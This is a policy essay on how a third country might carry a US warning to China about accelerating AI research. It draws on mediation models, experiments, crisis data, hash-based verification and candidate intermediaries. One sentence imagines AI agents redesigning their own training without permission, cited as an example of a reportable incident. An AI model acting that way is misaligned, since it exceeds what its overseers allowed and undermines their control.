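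Whether a sender speaks directly or uses an intermediary can indicate whether it has an agenda. A sender that has an agenda and cares little about its reputation is more likely than an honest one to speak directly, because it wants the message to have as much effect as possible. If it cares moderately about its reputation, it is more likely than an honest sender to use an intermediary. When a sender and an intermediary with an agenda both care little about their reputations, the sender may be more willing to use an intermediary that people already suspect of bias, since one that nobody suspects would take too little of the blame to make up for the lost credibility.

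If Washington sent its warning through a third country, Beijing would have to consider whether Washington had done so to avoid responsibility for a false alarm. Washington could reduce this suspicion by letting the intermediary confirm who had written the message and which agencies endorsed it. But Washington would then lose much of the deniability that might have led it to use an intermediary.

### How well the assumptions fit diplomacy

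The largest gains depend on a mediator that follows its rule even when doing so is painful. In the worked example with a bias of 0.2, when Washington reports a serious acceleration, the mediator must tell Beijing one time in sixteen that it is mild. If the mediator instead passed on every alarm, Beijing would respond less to calm messages, Washington would begin to exaggerate, and the result would return to that of direct talk. A real diplomat, such as a Swiss ambassador, seems unlikely to decide at random whether to deliver a warning this important.

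The mediator in Hörner and colleagues' model likewise has to quit some talks and let war follow. Kydd objects that a mediator who wants to prevent conflict would not do this. Hörner and colleagues answer that mediators and disputants both recognize the value of being able to quit, but they accept that mediation may lose its advantage if the mediator cannot commit to quitting. Casella and colleagues think the commitment is plausible for professional mediators with long-term reputations to protect. Corrao and Dai suggest that an algorithm or a fixed institutional procedure could apply a randomized rule. An algorithm would follow the rule reliably, but both governments would first have to agree to let it sometimes withhold a true warning.

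An unreliable line can also produce the noise. Goltsman and colleagues describe an equivalent arrangement, proposed by Andreas Blume, Oliver Board and Kohei Kawamura, in which a message sometimes gets lost and a random one arrives instead. Diplomats do garble messages, as the two versions of Zhou's 1950 warning show. But the errors help only if they happen at roughly the right rate and both governments know the rate. An error may also make an alarm sound worse, and in 1950 the American version was blunter than the Chinese one.

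The models with one informed sender also leave out Beijing's other sources of information. Chinese officials can read what American companies publish, ask their own laboratories whether the claims are plausible, and use spies. Arieli and colleagues note that with three or more informed senders, direct communication can achieve anything a mediator could. Several American companies and a government testing institute might be those senders if they had all seen the same evidence and could speak to Beijing separately. Washington would probably try to stop them, since the evidence could include commercial and military secrets.

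Beijing also has to know the direction and rough size of the bias. If it cannot tell whether Washington is exaggerating the acceleration or playing it down, it does not know which way to correct the message. Jain and Roy study the effect of public information that changes how far apart the two sides expect their aims to be. Suppose both think the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. They then talk as if it were 0.2, and Beijing's average loss from direct talk is 0.061. If a public event reveals the true bias before they talk, the average loss falls to 0.057. With the best mediator, the same event lowers the average loss from 0.053 to 0.050.

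Revealing more about the size of the conflict always helps when the mediator is ideal, but it can make direct talk worse. If the size could be either 0.1 or 0.2, revealing which it is raises direct talk's average loss from 0.043 to 0.046. Jain and Roy assume that neither side has private information about the conflict, but Washington would know its own motives better than Beijing would, and Beijing could learn only part of them from public events such as a new round of chip controls.

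Finally, the mediator has to keep the sender's original report secret. If Washington expects Beijing to see what it told the mediator, it will exaggerate just as it would if it spoke to Beijing directly, and the mediator's blurring will achieve nothing. The leaks in the diplomatic record, Yahya's slip to Farland in 1970 and the Iranian commander's television remarks in 2020, exposed messages that the intended recipient had already received. In an AI warning, a leak of the intermediary's notes of what Washington had said would be more damaging, and Chinese intelligence would have a strong reason to look for those notes.

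## Laboratory experiments and crisis statistics on mediation

In the models, a mediator that keeps each side's report secret makes both sides more honest and war less likely. Casella and colleagues tested both predictions at Columbia University with 144 people, most of them undergraduates. They used Hörner, Morelli and Squintani's game, in which each side knows only its own strength. Participants earned between $16 and $37, depending partly on how they played.

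The payoffs were the same as in the earlier example of two governments with secrets. There were 100 points to divide, or 70 after a war. Each player had a one-in-two chance of being strong in six of the twelve sessions and a one-in-three chance in the other six.

After practice rounds, everyone played three versions of the game. In direct talk, the players told each other whether they were strong or weak, or stayed silent, and then each demanded a share. With a computer mediator, they sent the same kind of message privately to a program, which either recommended a split or called off the talks. The program followed the rule that works best in theory, which the researchers displayed on a screen for everyone. In the third version, another participant acted as mediator, with no training and no announced rule.

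| | Direct talk | Human mediator | Computer mediator | Best result in theory with the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One in two players strong** | | | | |
| Weak players who admitted weakness | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
| Pairs that reached peace | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| **One in three players strong** | | | | |
| Weak players who admitted weakness | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| Pairs that reached peace | 49% | 40% | 46% | 78% |

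Confidentiality made weak players roughly twice as likely to tell the truth. Strong players had less reason to lie, and their honesty hardly varied between versions. But peace was about as common with the computer mediator as with direct talk, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. Direct talk did about as well as expected. When half the players were strong, a simple pattern of play without a mediator would have led to peace 59 percent of the time, close to the 57 percent in the lab. The mediator fell more than 30 points short of what it could have achieved in theory.

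### Why more honesty did not bring more peace

Much of the shortfall came from strong players who refused equal splits. When half the players are strong, the program's offers of 50 hide the opponent's strength. If everyone is honest, a strong player who receives such an offer has a four-in-seven chance of facing another strong player. Fighting would bring 35 points against a strong opponent and 70 against a weak one. At those odds the average is 50, so the player has no reason to refuse.

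A few lies upset this balance. The program proposes equal splits more often when both players claim to be strong. If 40 percent of weak players falsely claim to be strong, roughly as many as in the lab, a strong player offered an equal split is more likely to be facing a weak opponent. Fighting is then worth about 51 points to the strong player, even if everyone else accepts. Casella and colleagues prove that any lying, however rare, makes refusal the better choice for an honest strong player. In the lab, these players turned down more than a third of the equal splits they were offered. Weak players who lied also caused wars directly, because the program often called off talks when both players claimed to be strong.

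Individual players lost little from these choices. When playing as strong, 93 percent of participants earned within 5 percent of the most they could have, given how the others played, and 64 percent did when playing as weak. Players had little incentive to correct mistakes this small, but together the mistakes caused many more wars. In theory, a simpler rule that hides nothing would produce peace 80 percent of the time instead of 87.5 percent, but honest strong players would still want to accept its offers if a few others lied. Casella and colleagues suggest that a rule that tolerates some lying in this way might work better in practice.

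The human mediators did worse than the computer, partly because weak players were less honest with them. The human mediators also called off the talks less often. When half the players were strong and both sides claimed to be strong, they did so 36 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the computer. They earned more from an accepted proposal than from walking away, as a real mediator probably would. But they were students who changed partners every round and had no reputation to protect, so the result is weak evidence about experienced diplomats.

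### An experiment closer to a warning

In the Columbia game, a player's honest message went to the mediator, and the opponent saw only a recommendation. The experiment therefore gives better evidence about what the mediator learned than about what the opponent learned. *Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2019; published in the Journal of Economic Theory in 2023) describes an experiment closer to a warning, with one informed sender and one receiver who has to decide what to do.

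The sender learns which of two equally likely situations is real. The sender gains if the receiver knows the truth in the first situation, but wants to hide it in the second. The receiver can choose a response suited to either situation, or a safe response that does reasonably well in both. In the second situation, the sender would earn 10 points if the receiver learned the truth, but 80 if the receiver believed it was the first. The receiver therefore has no reason to believe direct messages and should always choose the safe response, which gives both players an average of 95 points.

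The mediator is a fixed rule. When a sender wants to be known, the rule replaces their message half the time with the message of a sender who wants to hide. A sender who wants to hide can then tell the truth and still be mistaken for the other kind. If both players follow their incentives, the sender's average rises to 107.5 points and the receiver's to 100.

Blume and colleagues found that behaviour moved in the predicted direction. As participants gained experience, their most common strategy was to report honestly when they used the mediator and to send the same message whatever the truth when they talked directly. The mediator raised earnings moderately. Wording the messages as reports ("the situation is this") or as advice ("do this") made no difference.

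The receivers' behaviour is more worrying for anyone planning to send a warning, because they read too much into both direct and mediated messages. On average they earned less than the 95 points they could have expected by ignoring every message and playing safe. In direct talk they earned less than 90, which the safe response guaranteed even in the worse situation. Many senders also kept hiding the truth when the mediator gave them good reason to report it. A mediator can therefore get senders to report more honestly without receivers making good use of the reports. Washington made the opposite mistake in 1950, giving China's warning too little weight, but officials in a crisis have strong prior beliefs about their rival, which the receivers in this game lacked.

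### What the crisis data show

Statistics on real crises cover governments with far more at stake than participants in laboratory experiments. Many of these statistics come from the International Crisis Behavior project, a catalogue of international crises since 1918. Casella and colleagues cite estimates that mediators took part in about a third of all international crises since the First World War, and in almost two-thirds of those between 1990 and 1996.

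Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues (2003), in *Mediating International Crises*, compared crises in this catalogue with and without mediators. Mediated crises more often ended in compromise and formal agreement, and tension between the two sides was more likely to ease over the long term. In simulated crises the team ran with human subjects, mediation again made agreement more likely, shortened the crises and left the parties more satisfied with the outcome.

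The simulations seem to contradict the Columbia result, but their mediators could do more. In a later book with the same title, Wilkenfeld, Young and colleagues (2006) distinguish three styles of mediation. Facilitation means helping the parties communicate, which is closest to relay and good offices. Formulation means proposing agreements, and manipulation means pressing the parties with rewards or sanctions. The Columbia computer could recommend a split, but it could not argue for it, revise it after an objection or offer players anything for accepting it. Some of the benefit in the simulations may have come from mediators doing these things.

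Historical data give some support to this explanation. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) studied the three styles in crises from 1918 to 2001. Manipulation did most to produce formal agreements and help end the crisis, while facilitation did most to reduce tension afterwards. An intermediary carrying an AI warning would mainly be facilitating, so facilitation's apparent effect on later relations is more relevant here than its record on agreements. However, governments that let a third party talk to both of them may already have been on their way to better relations.

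### Informed and biased mediators

Researchers also broadly agree that information helps mediators succeed. Burcu Savun's *Information, Bias, and Mediation Success* (2008) attributes much of a mediator's success to its ability to pass on credible information. Rauchhaus's *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (2006) found that mediation aimed at what the two sides did not know about each other was highly effective and outperformed other kinds of intervention, including coercion. *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation*, by Wiegand, Rowland-Carlin and Keels, argues that diplomats who know the country and the fighters well are harder to mislead. This fits the models, in which an intermediary that can check the sender's claims does better than one that cannot.

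There is much less agreement about bias. *What's so Bad about Bias*, from the International Center for Cooperation and Conflict Resolution, notes that the United Nations included impartiality among eight fundamentals of effective mediation in its 2012 guidance. Rauchhaus's statistics also favoured impartial mediators, whereas Kydd's model suggests that a partial one is more believable. Salamanca's *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution* reports Kydd's explanation that the two define bias differently. Kydd means that the mediator shares one side's preferences, while Rauchhaus means that it wants a more extreme outcome than either side does. A state that wanted China to stay competitive in AI would be biased in Kydd's sense but probably not in Rauchhaus's.

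The direction of the bias may matter too. Salamanca cites a 2007 study by Isak Svensson, which found that in civil wars, mediators biased towards the government were effective, while those biased towards the rebels had no significant effect. One reason, based on Salamanca's own model, is that the rebels know how strong they are and the government has to decide what to concede, so a mediator who wants to protect the rebels may pass on nothing useful. For an AI warning, Washington would be in the rebels' position, because it holds the information and Beijing decides how to respond. Under this model, an intermediary that leans towards Beijing would therefore be preferable.

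An impartial mediator can still be believable. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue that a democratic mediator has more reason to be honest, because its press is more likely to expose a lie and its voters may punish one.

Several mediators with different loyalties may do better than one. *Leanings and Dealings*, a study of international organizations that mediated in civil wars between 1975 and 2004, found that those whose members supported both sides did better than those whose members had no stake. Menninga (2024), in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, similarly finds that mediation works better when the mediators' biases cover both sides. She argues that each side then has a sympathetic mediator and worries less that the other will break the agreement. An AI warning without an agreement would not raise that worry. Two intermediaries might still help, since each could check what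 the other had told Beijing, but the civil war studies do not test this.

### Why mediators can look worse than they are

All these statistics are hard to interpret because governments do not call in mediators at random. Crises with and without mediators therefore differ from the start. Menninga writes that mediators usually get the most difficult cases, which the parties could not settle by themselves. Leaders are also more willing to accept a mediator when peace requires unpopular concessions, because they can blame the mediator for them.

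Suppose there are 100 mild crises and 100 severe ones. Without an intermediary, 80 percent of the mild crises and 20 percent of the severe ones end in agreement. An intermediary raises the chance of agreement by ten percentage points in either kind, but governments use one in 20 of the mild crises and 80 of the severe ones.

| | Mild crises settled | Severe crises settled | All crises settled |
|---|---|---|---|
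| With an intermediary | 18 of 20 (90%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |
| Without an intermediary | 64 of 80 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |

Intermediaries helped in every kind of crisis, but the totals alone make them appear to reduce the chance of agreement by 26 percentage points. Comparing crises of equal difficulty would correct this, but that is hard in practice because the governments involved know things about their dispute that datasets don't include.

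Selection can also make mediators look more effective than they are. Two governments that already want to settle may invite a mediator to help with the details, and the mediator will then seem to have caused an agreement they would have reached anyway. *Dispute or Mediator*, a study of mediator selection and success, found that mediation succeeded more often when the warring parties proposed it than when an outsider did. This is what one would expect if the parties' willingness to settle explained much of the success. After allowing for selection, the study still found that forceful strategies and mediation by several mediators worked better.

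Mediated crises more often end in agreement, but this raw comparison understates mediators' effect if they mostly got the hardest cases and overstates it if they mostly got willing parties, in which case the true effect could even have been zero. The simulations avoid much of this problem because researchers, not the parties, decided which crises had a mediator, but the players were not risking a war.

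The choice of mediator distorts the estimates further. Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to mediate it. Suppose an impartial mediator raises the chance of agreement by 20 points and a biased one by 5, and that biased states carry out four mediations in five. The average effect is then 8 points, less than half the effect of an impartial mediator. Beber's argument depends on biased mediators being relatively ineffective, and his support for that claim is qualitative. If Kydd is right about bias, the average could instead overstate what an impartial mediator could do.

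### Agreements are not the same as understanding

Better statistics would still not measure whether a warning worked, because researchers count agreements, lower tension and the end of crises. A warning works when the receiver correctly understands what the sender knows. Zhou's message through India in 1950 would count as a failure in such data because the war widened, although the threat reached Washington quickly and few officials doubted that it came from him. Pakistan's ceasefire announcement of April 2026 would count as a success, despite the confusion over Lebanon.

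A warning about AI may not include a request for an agreement. If Beijing read the American evidence, believed it and decided to carry on as before, the intermediary would have succeeded, but a crisis dataset would record no effect. To measure the intermediary's contribution, researchers would need to know how likely Chinese officials thought an acceleration was before and after the message, and how much that estimate would have changed if Washington had told them directly. Historians can sometimes piece together the first comparison from declassified memos, but never the second, because each warning arrives only once. An experiment could supply both by giving some players a warning directly and others the same warning through a third party, and asking all of them how far they believed it.

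## What an AI acceleration warning would require of its carrier

The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to build in September 2026 may not cover an AI acceleration warning. In their proposed rules for such a channel, Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) define an AI incident as a discrete event in which the malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow-onset problems, which they think need sustained work instead of an emergency response.

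Karson and Koh's examples of slow-onset problems are models whose performance gradually degrades or drifts, so they probably had worsening systems in mind rather than faster research. In any case, an acceleration doesn't meet their definition, because a company whose AI does more of its research each month has had no malfunction and nobody is in immediate danger. They would also limit the channel to factual, technical information about incidents and keep intelligence exchange off it, which would exclude much of the evidence behind a forecast.

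### The same gap in the official texts

The two governments' announcements are shorter and vaguer. The White House described a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term. China's State Council used the same phrase with "AI" in place of "SI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither sentence defines "incident". Treasury Secretary Bessent has since narrowed the phrase to "serious incidents", The Straits Times reported.

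The Chinese wording is slightly broader. Caixin calls the subject of the channel *shijian*, which can mean an event as well as an incident. However, 聯合新聞網 described it as a channel for major sudden incidents, and a trend that builds over months is not sudden. That wording appears in a single press report and may be the reporter's own.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished deliberate attacks using AI from accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research. The second category comes closer to covering an acceleration warning. It would include AI agents that began redesigning their own training without permission, but not a rise in automation that the company had planned.

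*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) points out that the 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear accidents also covered warnings of planned missile launches, and suggests that an AI agreement could likewise require notice of major training runs. Unlike a training run, an acceleration has no obvious start date, so the governments would have to choose a threshold, such as AI leading half of the research at any one company. Even the company might not see the threshold coming. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University told a forum in Hong Kong that AI companies might get no advance notice that one of their models was about to exceed its limits (Free Press Journal, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*).

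The dialogue on risks and benefits, which the two governments announced alongside the incident channel, is a better fit for an acceleration warning. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen in November, he called for more communication to guard against the safety risks of AI (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026), a broader subject than incidents. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body that would routinely share information on AI risks as well as handle incidents. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, suggest that each side might promise to contact the other between meetings about an "extraordinary or urgent development", a phrase that would cover an acceleration.

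A rule like that for the dialogue would remove one of the main reasons to use an intermediary. No such rule is public. Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

### How quickly the warning would go out of date

In 1970–71 Washington waited 132 days for Beijing's answer to its note of 16 December. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says that the time horizons of AI models double roughly every four months, so they would slightly more than double during a wait that long. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months in May 2026, using tasks that models complete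 80 percent of the time.

This comparison makes intermediaries look slower than they are. Pakistan spent only 26 of the 132 days carrying messages, and in 26 days the horizon would grow by about 16 percent. The other 106 days passed on the Chinese side, and a faster messenger could not have shortened that delay. Delivery is also easier now. Ruhl recounts that before the 1963 hotline, Soviet diplomats in Washington gave telegrams to a messenger and hoped he would go straight to the Western Union office.

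The time horizon is also a poor measure of the acceleration that a warning would be about. It tracks the length of the tasks that models can finish in tests, which may rise steadily while research speeds up only a little. METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models reached that level in spring 2026. The four-month figure describes the existing trend, whereas a warning would be that the trend was about to steepen. If the doubling time fell to two months, the horizon would grow about four and a half times in 132 days.

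Figures about AI research can become misleading within weeks, whereas Nixon's invitation was still valid when Zhou answered it. The sender should therefore date its measurements and say when it expects to replace them. The intermediary should have permission in advance to deliver updates, because if Washington had to approve each new figure separately, Beijing might still be studying the old one when the next was ready.

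### What the intermediary's staff would have to understand

MacCarthy and Schonander attribute the failure of the 2024 talks in Switzerland to who attended. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted to politics and trade. An intermediary could repeat the mistake by having an ambassador deliver a statistical argument to a foreign ministry. Karson and Koh write that China's foreign ministry lacks technical expertise, but that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator, has it. The intermediary would need someone who could answer that agency's questions, and would have to get the agency included in the meeting.

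Chinese experts would first ask whether Anthropic's figure of 26 percent refers to tasks, working hours or computing power, and what it means for Claude to "lead" research that people still supervise. A translator might choose *zhudao* for "leads", but that word can also mean "dominates". The experts would also ask who did the rating. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful figures with vested interests. An American company's rating of its own work would be open to the same objection.

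The staff would also have to explain how the share of research that AI does relates to the speed of progress. Suppose research is a series of tasks done one after another, and AI finishes its share instantly while people take as long as before. If AI does 26 percent of the work, the rest takes 74 percent of the original time, so research goes 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. At 80 percent it goes 5 times as fast, and at 95 percent, 20 times. Under these assumptions, a rise from 1 to 26 percent adds only about a third to the speed, while the smaller rise from 80 to 95 percent quadruples it.

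In real research, AI takes time to do its tasks, experiments have to wait for computing power, and people have to check the results, all of which lower these figures. AI may also try ideas that nobody would have had time for, which raises them. A researcher who had trained large models could discuss these complications, unlike a diplomat reading from a prepared note.

A few knowledgeable people could explain the measure, but the intermediary would need access to the company to check it. Its team could draw its own random sample from the company's records of research tasks, then have its own experts rate the tasks without seeing the company's ratings. It would also need to find out whether the company had changed its definition of "leading" between measurements, and whether the records covered all of the company's projects. Watching a model complete a few of the tasks would help show that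 the records were genuine.

American law might not let foreign experts test the models that matter most. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in July that the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. Foreign experts would probably need special permission to test such models. They would also learn very valuable commercial information, so American companies would have reason to resist. Beijing might wonder whether the intermediary was vouching for the evidence in return for access.

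### How far a check could raise belief

An example with invented numbers shows how much an intermediary could gain by checking the evidence. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 10 percent chance that American AI research is really accelerating. It expects Washington to send a warning 90 percent of the time if the acceleration is real. If the acceleration is not real, it expects a warning 30 percent of the time, because Washington may be mistaken or want concessions. The intermediary examines each warning and passes on 90 percent of the true ones and 20 percent of the false ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 imaginary cases.

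| | Acceleration is real | Acceleration is not real | Chance that it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any message | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Washington sends a warning | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| Intermediary checks the warning and passes it on | 81 | 54 | 60% |

If the intermediary only relays the warning, Beijing's belief rises from 10 to 25 percent, the same as if Washington had sent it directly. If the intermediary checks the warning before passing it on, Beijing's belief rises to 60 percent, because the check removes four in five false warnings but only one in ten true ones.

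It would be better for the intermediary to deliver every warning along with its verdict, so that the nine true warnings that fail the check still reach Beijing. Beijing would then believe a confirmed warning at 60 percent, as before, but an unconfirmed one at only 4 percent, below the 10 percent it started with. Just 9 of the 225 unconfirmed warnings would be true. A bluff would therefore usually gain Washington much less than through a plain relay, which raises Beijing's belief to 25 percent. But a sender with sound evidence that is hard to demonstrate would also risk lowering Beijing's belief.

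The result depends on whether the check is independent. If Washington could fake evidence well enough to get 60 percent of false warnings past the intermediary, a confirmed warning would raise Beijing's belief only to 33 percent. Beijing also has to know roughly how often the intermediary is wrong, and an intermediary that has never checked an AI warning has no track record to estimate this from.

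Beijing's starting belief may be higher than 10 percent. The panellists in Hong Kong reportedly agreed that the AI industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build their own successors with little human help. But they were experts, not the officials who would decide how to respond. If Beijing started at 30 percent, an unchecked warning would raise its belief to 56 percent and a checked one to 85 percent.

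Someone who believes AI is accelerating may still not want to slow it down. Another speaker in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, rejected calls for a slowdown, saying "Development is paramount." If the intermediary persuaded Beijing that the United States was about to pull ahead, Beijing might speed up its own programme.

### Confirming that nobody altered the file

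Beijing would need to know that the evidence it received was the evidence Washington had sent. It can check this with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash for a file of any length. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

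Washington would calculate the hash before giving the file to the intermediary and send it to Beijing by another route, such as the American embassy. Beijing would calculate the hash of the file it received and compare the two. A match would show that the intermediary had not altered the file. The hash must travel separately because an intermediary that carried both could change the file and replace the hash to match. A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check, would remove the need for a separate route and also show who had approved the file. It would have helped in 2003, when American officials could not tell which parts of an unsigned fax came from Iran. However, signing a message would also make it hard for the sender to disown it later.

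A matching hash does not show that the evidence is true or complete, because a forged table can have a valid hash, as can an accurate one that omits inconvenient months. The hash does not keep the contents secret either, so Washington would still have to encrypt the file. Each hash also covers only one version of the file, so a Chinese translation would need its own.

A further difficulty arises if the intermediary has seen more than Beijing is allowed to see. Washington might show the intermediary's team the full research records but send Beijing only a summary. Beijing could use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the summary, but would have to take the intermediary's word that the summary matched the records.

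Washington could also use a hash to prove that it had made a prediction in advance. It would write a forecast, give Beijing the hash, and hand over the forecast months later. Beijing could then confirm that Washington had not rewritten the forecast after seeing what happened. Washington should add a long random string to the forecast before hashing it, because otherwise Beijing could work out a short forecast by hashing likely guesses until one matched. Washington should also send only one hash, because if it sent hashes of fifty different forecasts, it could reveal only the one that came true.

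### A hypothetical warning from sender to receipt

Suppose that in March 2027 the US government decides to warn China through a middle power that has its own AI testing institute. The main text might read:

> As of 1 March, AI systems led about half of the research at two American companies, up from about a quarter six months earlier. People still set the priorities and approve the results. We think it more likely than not that progress will be at least twice as fast by next March. We expect one of the companies to release a model by 30 June that can complete the attached research task unaided. We are not asking China to slow its work. Please confirm receipt.

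The warning could be delayed before it leaves Washington, because the companies object to releasing their figures and the agencies disagree about the forecast. An official who fears a row in Congress could also soften it by changing "more likely than not" to "possible". Neither the intermediary nor Beijing could detect this change, because Washington would calculate the hash from the softened text. In this example, the White House approves the original wording on 15 March.

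The intermediary's team starts work at a secure site in the United States the next day. Both governments have agreed to a limit of ten days, since experts can always find another record to examine. People at two companies, several American agencies and a foreign government know the warning is coming, and investors would pay well for that information. A leak would do the most harm at this stage, because Chinese officials would first learn of the warning from a newspaper and might assume that Washington had planted the story. To reduce the risk, the records stay at the site, and the team leaves with only its written verdict.

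On 27 March an envoy delivers the file in Beijing while the American embassy hands over the hash. The envoy could soften the message in conversation, perhaps by saying that Americans get nervous about these things. A written verdict in both languages limits the effect of such a remark, although the officials may remember it better than the document. The team's technical lead attends to answer questions, and Washington has asked that someone from the Cyberspace Administration attend too.

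The risk of misreading is greatest after the meeting, when a Chinese official has to reduce the file to a one-page summary for the leadership. The summary could turn "led about half of the research" into a claim that AI has replaced half of America's researchers. The leaders might also take the warning as a boast or as part of a campaign to hold China back. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly urged caution about the speed of AI, so an official warning on the same subject could look coordinated with them. The sentence saying that Washington is not asking China to slow its work should help, unless Washington announces new chip controls in the same week.

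Beijing replies on 29 March, four weeks after the measurement. If it writes only "received", Washington knows only that the file arrived. The intermediary should ask Beijing to return the hash and restate the main claims in its own words, much as a pilot repeats an instruction back to air traffic control. Zhou did something similar in May 1971 when he listed the dates of the messages he had received, though he did not repeat what they said. A restatement would not commit Beijing to believing the warning, and the technical staff could correct any mistakes in it. If Beijing refused to put anything in writing, the envoy would have to report what the officials seemed to have understood, and Washington would be relying on one diplomat's account, as it was with the Swiss ambassador's fax from Tehran.

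## Which states could carry such a warning between Washington and Beijing

The middle power in that example is unnamed because no state is publicly recorded as having carried such a warning about AI. The evidence on real candidates comes from official statements, outside proposals, experts' arguments and each state's conduct in other disputes. What a state has done deserves the most weight. Switzerland, for example, has hosted American and Chinese officials for talks on AI, whereas the plan for the Vatican to mediate between them is one author's suggestion.

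A good intermediary could reach people close to both Trump and Xi, and would have a record of keeping secrets and experts who understood the evidence. It would also depend so little on American or Chinese chips and models that neither government could easily punish it for an unwelcome verdict. None of the six candidates below has all of these advantages.

### Singapore

Singapore's ministers travel easily between the two capitals. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, visited both in June 2025. The following month he told an audience in Colorado that Singapore did not want to choose sides, and that both powers had assured it they would not force it to (transcript in Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Working Visit by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan to Aspen*, 2025). American diplomats tend to meet the Singaporeans before they talk to the Chinese, according to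 The Diplomat's *Singapore Is a Vital Sounding Board for US China Policy* (2025). That is good evidence of access to Washington, but it does not show that Chinese diplomats consult Singapore in the same way.

Balakrishnan also described the problem that an intermediary might solve. He recalled the 2001 collision near Hainan and asked his audience to imagine a similar incident today, when neither side could be sure that anyone would listen if it called. But he proposed that the two powers talk to each other, and he did not offer to carry their messages.

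The Star's *Singapore will be useful to all global partners* (2025) reports that he said that September that Singapore would be useful to all its partners but would not let them make use of it. He also stressed honesty with both Washington and Beijing. Singapore might well agree to deliver an openly American message. In 1971 Kissinger asked Yahya Khan to pass off an American request as his own opinion, and Singapore would be much less likely to agree to that.

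In AI, Singapore has mainly brought scientists together. In 2025 it hosted the conference behind the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, a list of research problems drawn up by scientists from countries including the United States and China. A second edition was in preparation by February 2026, according to Digital Watch. Singapore has shown it can get researchers from both countries to agree on a text, but they did not speak for their governments and the text contained no secrets.

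Singapore also has some technical experience. It takes part in joint testing with the international network of AI institutes and has run two rounds of a red-teaming challenge, in which participants try to make AI systems misbehave, according to *Closing remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*. Verifying an American company's claims about its own research would be much harder, and Singapore's experts would need American permission to see the evidence. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, warned in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026) that countries may come to rely on AI systems that they "do not control and cannot fully inspect".

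Singapore's dependence on American chips is its greatest weakness. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that companies would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in third countries, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge* reports that American-owned data centres in Singapore may qualify for an exemption that local companies such as Singtel cannot claim.

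The next day, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but could help American officials check how local data centres use their chips, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. If Singapore vouched for an American warning while its companies were applying for American licences, Beijing would have reason to doubt Singapore's judgement.

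Even so, Singapore would not necessarily say what Washington wanted. Its home affairs ministry has complained, according to The Straits Times, that American investigators did little to help its inquiry into the sale of servers. Singapore also has a strong record of hosting sensitive meetings. Xi met Ma Ying-jeou, then president of Taiwan, there in 2015, and the two sides announced the meeting only a few days beforehand.

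### Switzerland

Switzerland hosted the 2024 talks on AI and, a year later, the trade talks at which Scott Bessent and He Lifeng agreed to a tariff truce. Bessent and He now lead the AI dialogue.

In 2024 the Swiss hosted the talks but did not mediate. American officials still disagree about what the Chinese delegation meant when it dismissed their fears of runaway AI. Jake Sullivan thinks Chinese officials really found such risks abstract, because they were less focused than the Americans on building AI that matches people at every intellectual task. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that the Chinese were as uninterested as they claimed, the Los Angeles Times reported. A mediator might have helped settle the question by asking the Chinese privately, which a host who doesn't join the talks can't do.

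Switzerland has the best record of discretion among these candidates, and its foreign ministry already has secure procedures for carrying messages between Washington and Tehran. It would have to set up a similar arrangement with Beijing, since its mandate covers only Iran.

Switzerland has people who have trained a large language model, Apertus, which Swiss universities released in 2025. However, they used American chips, and the model was well behind the best American ones. Switzerland was not a founding member of the network of AI institutes, and its neutrality has not protected it from American chip controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration left it off a list of 18 close partners that could buy advanced chips without limits on quantity, although the Trump administration dropped that rule in May.

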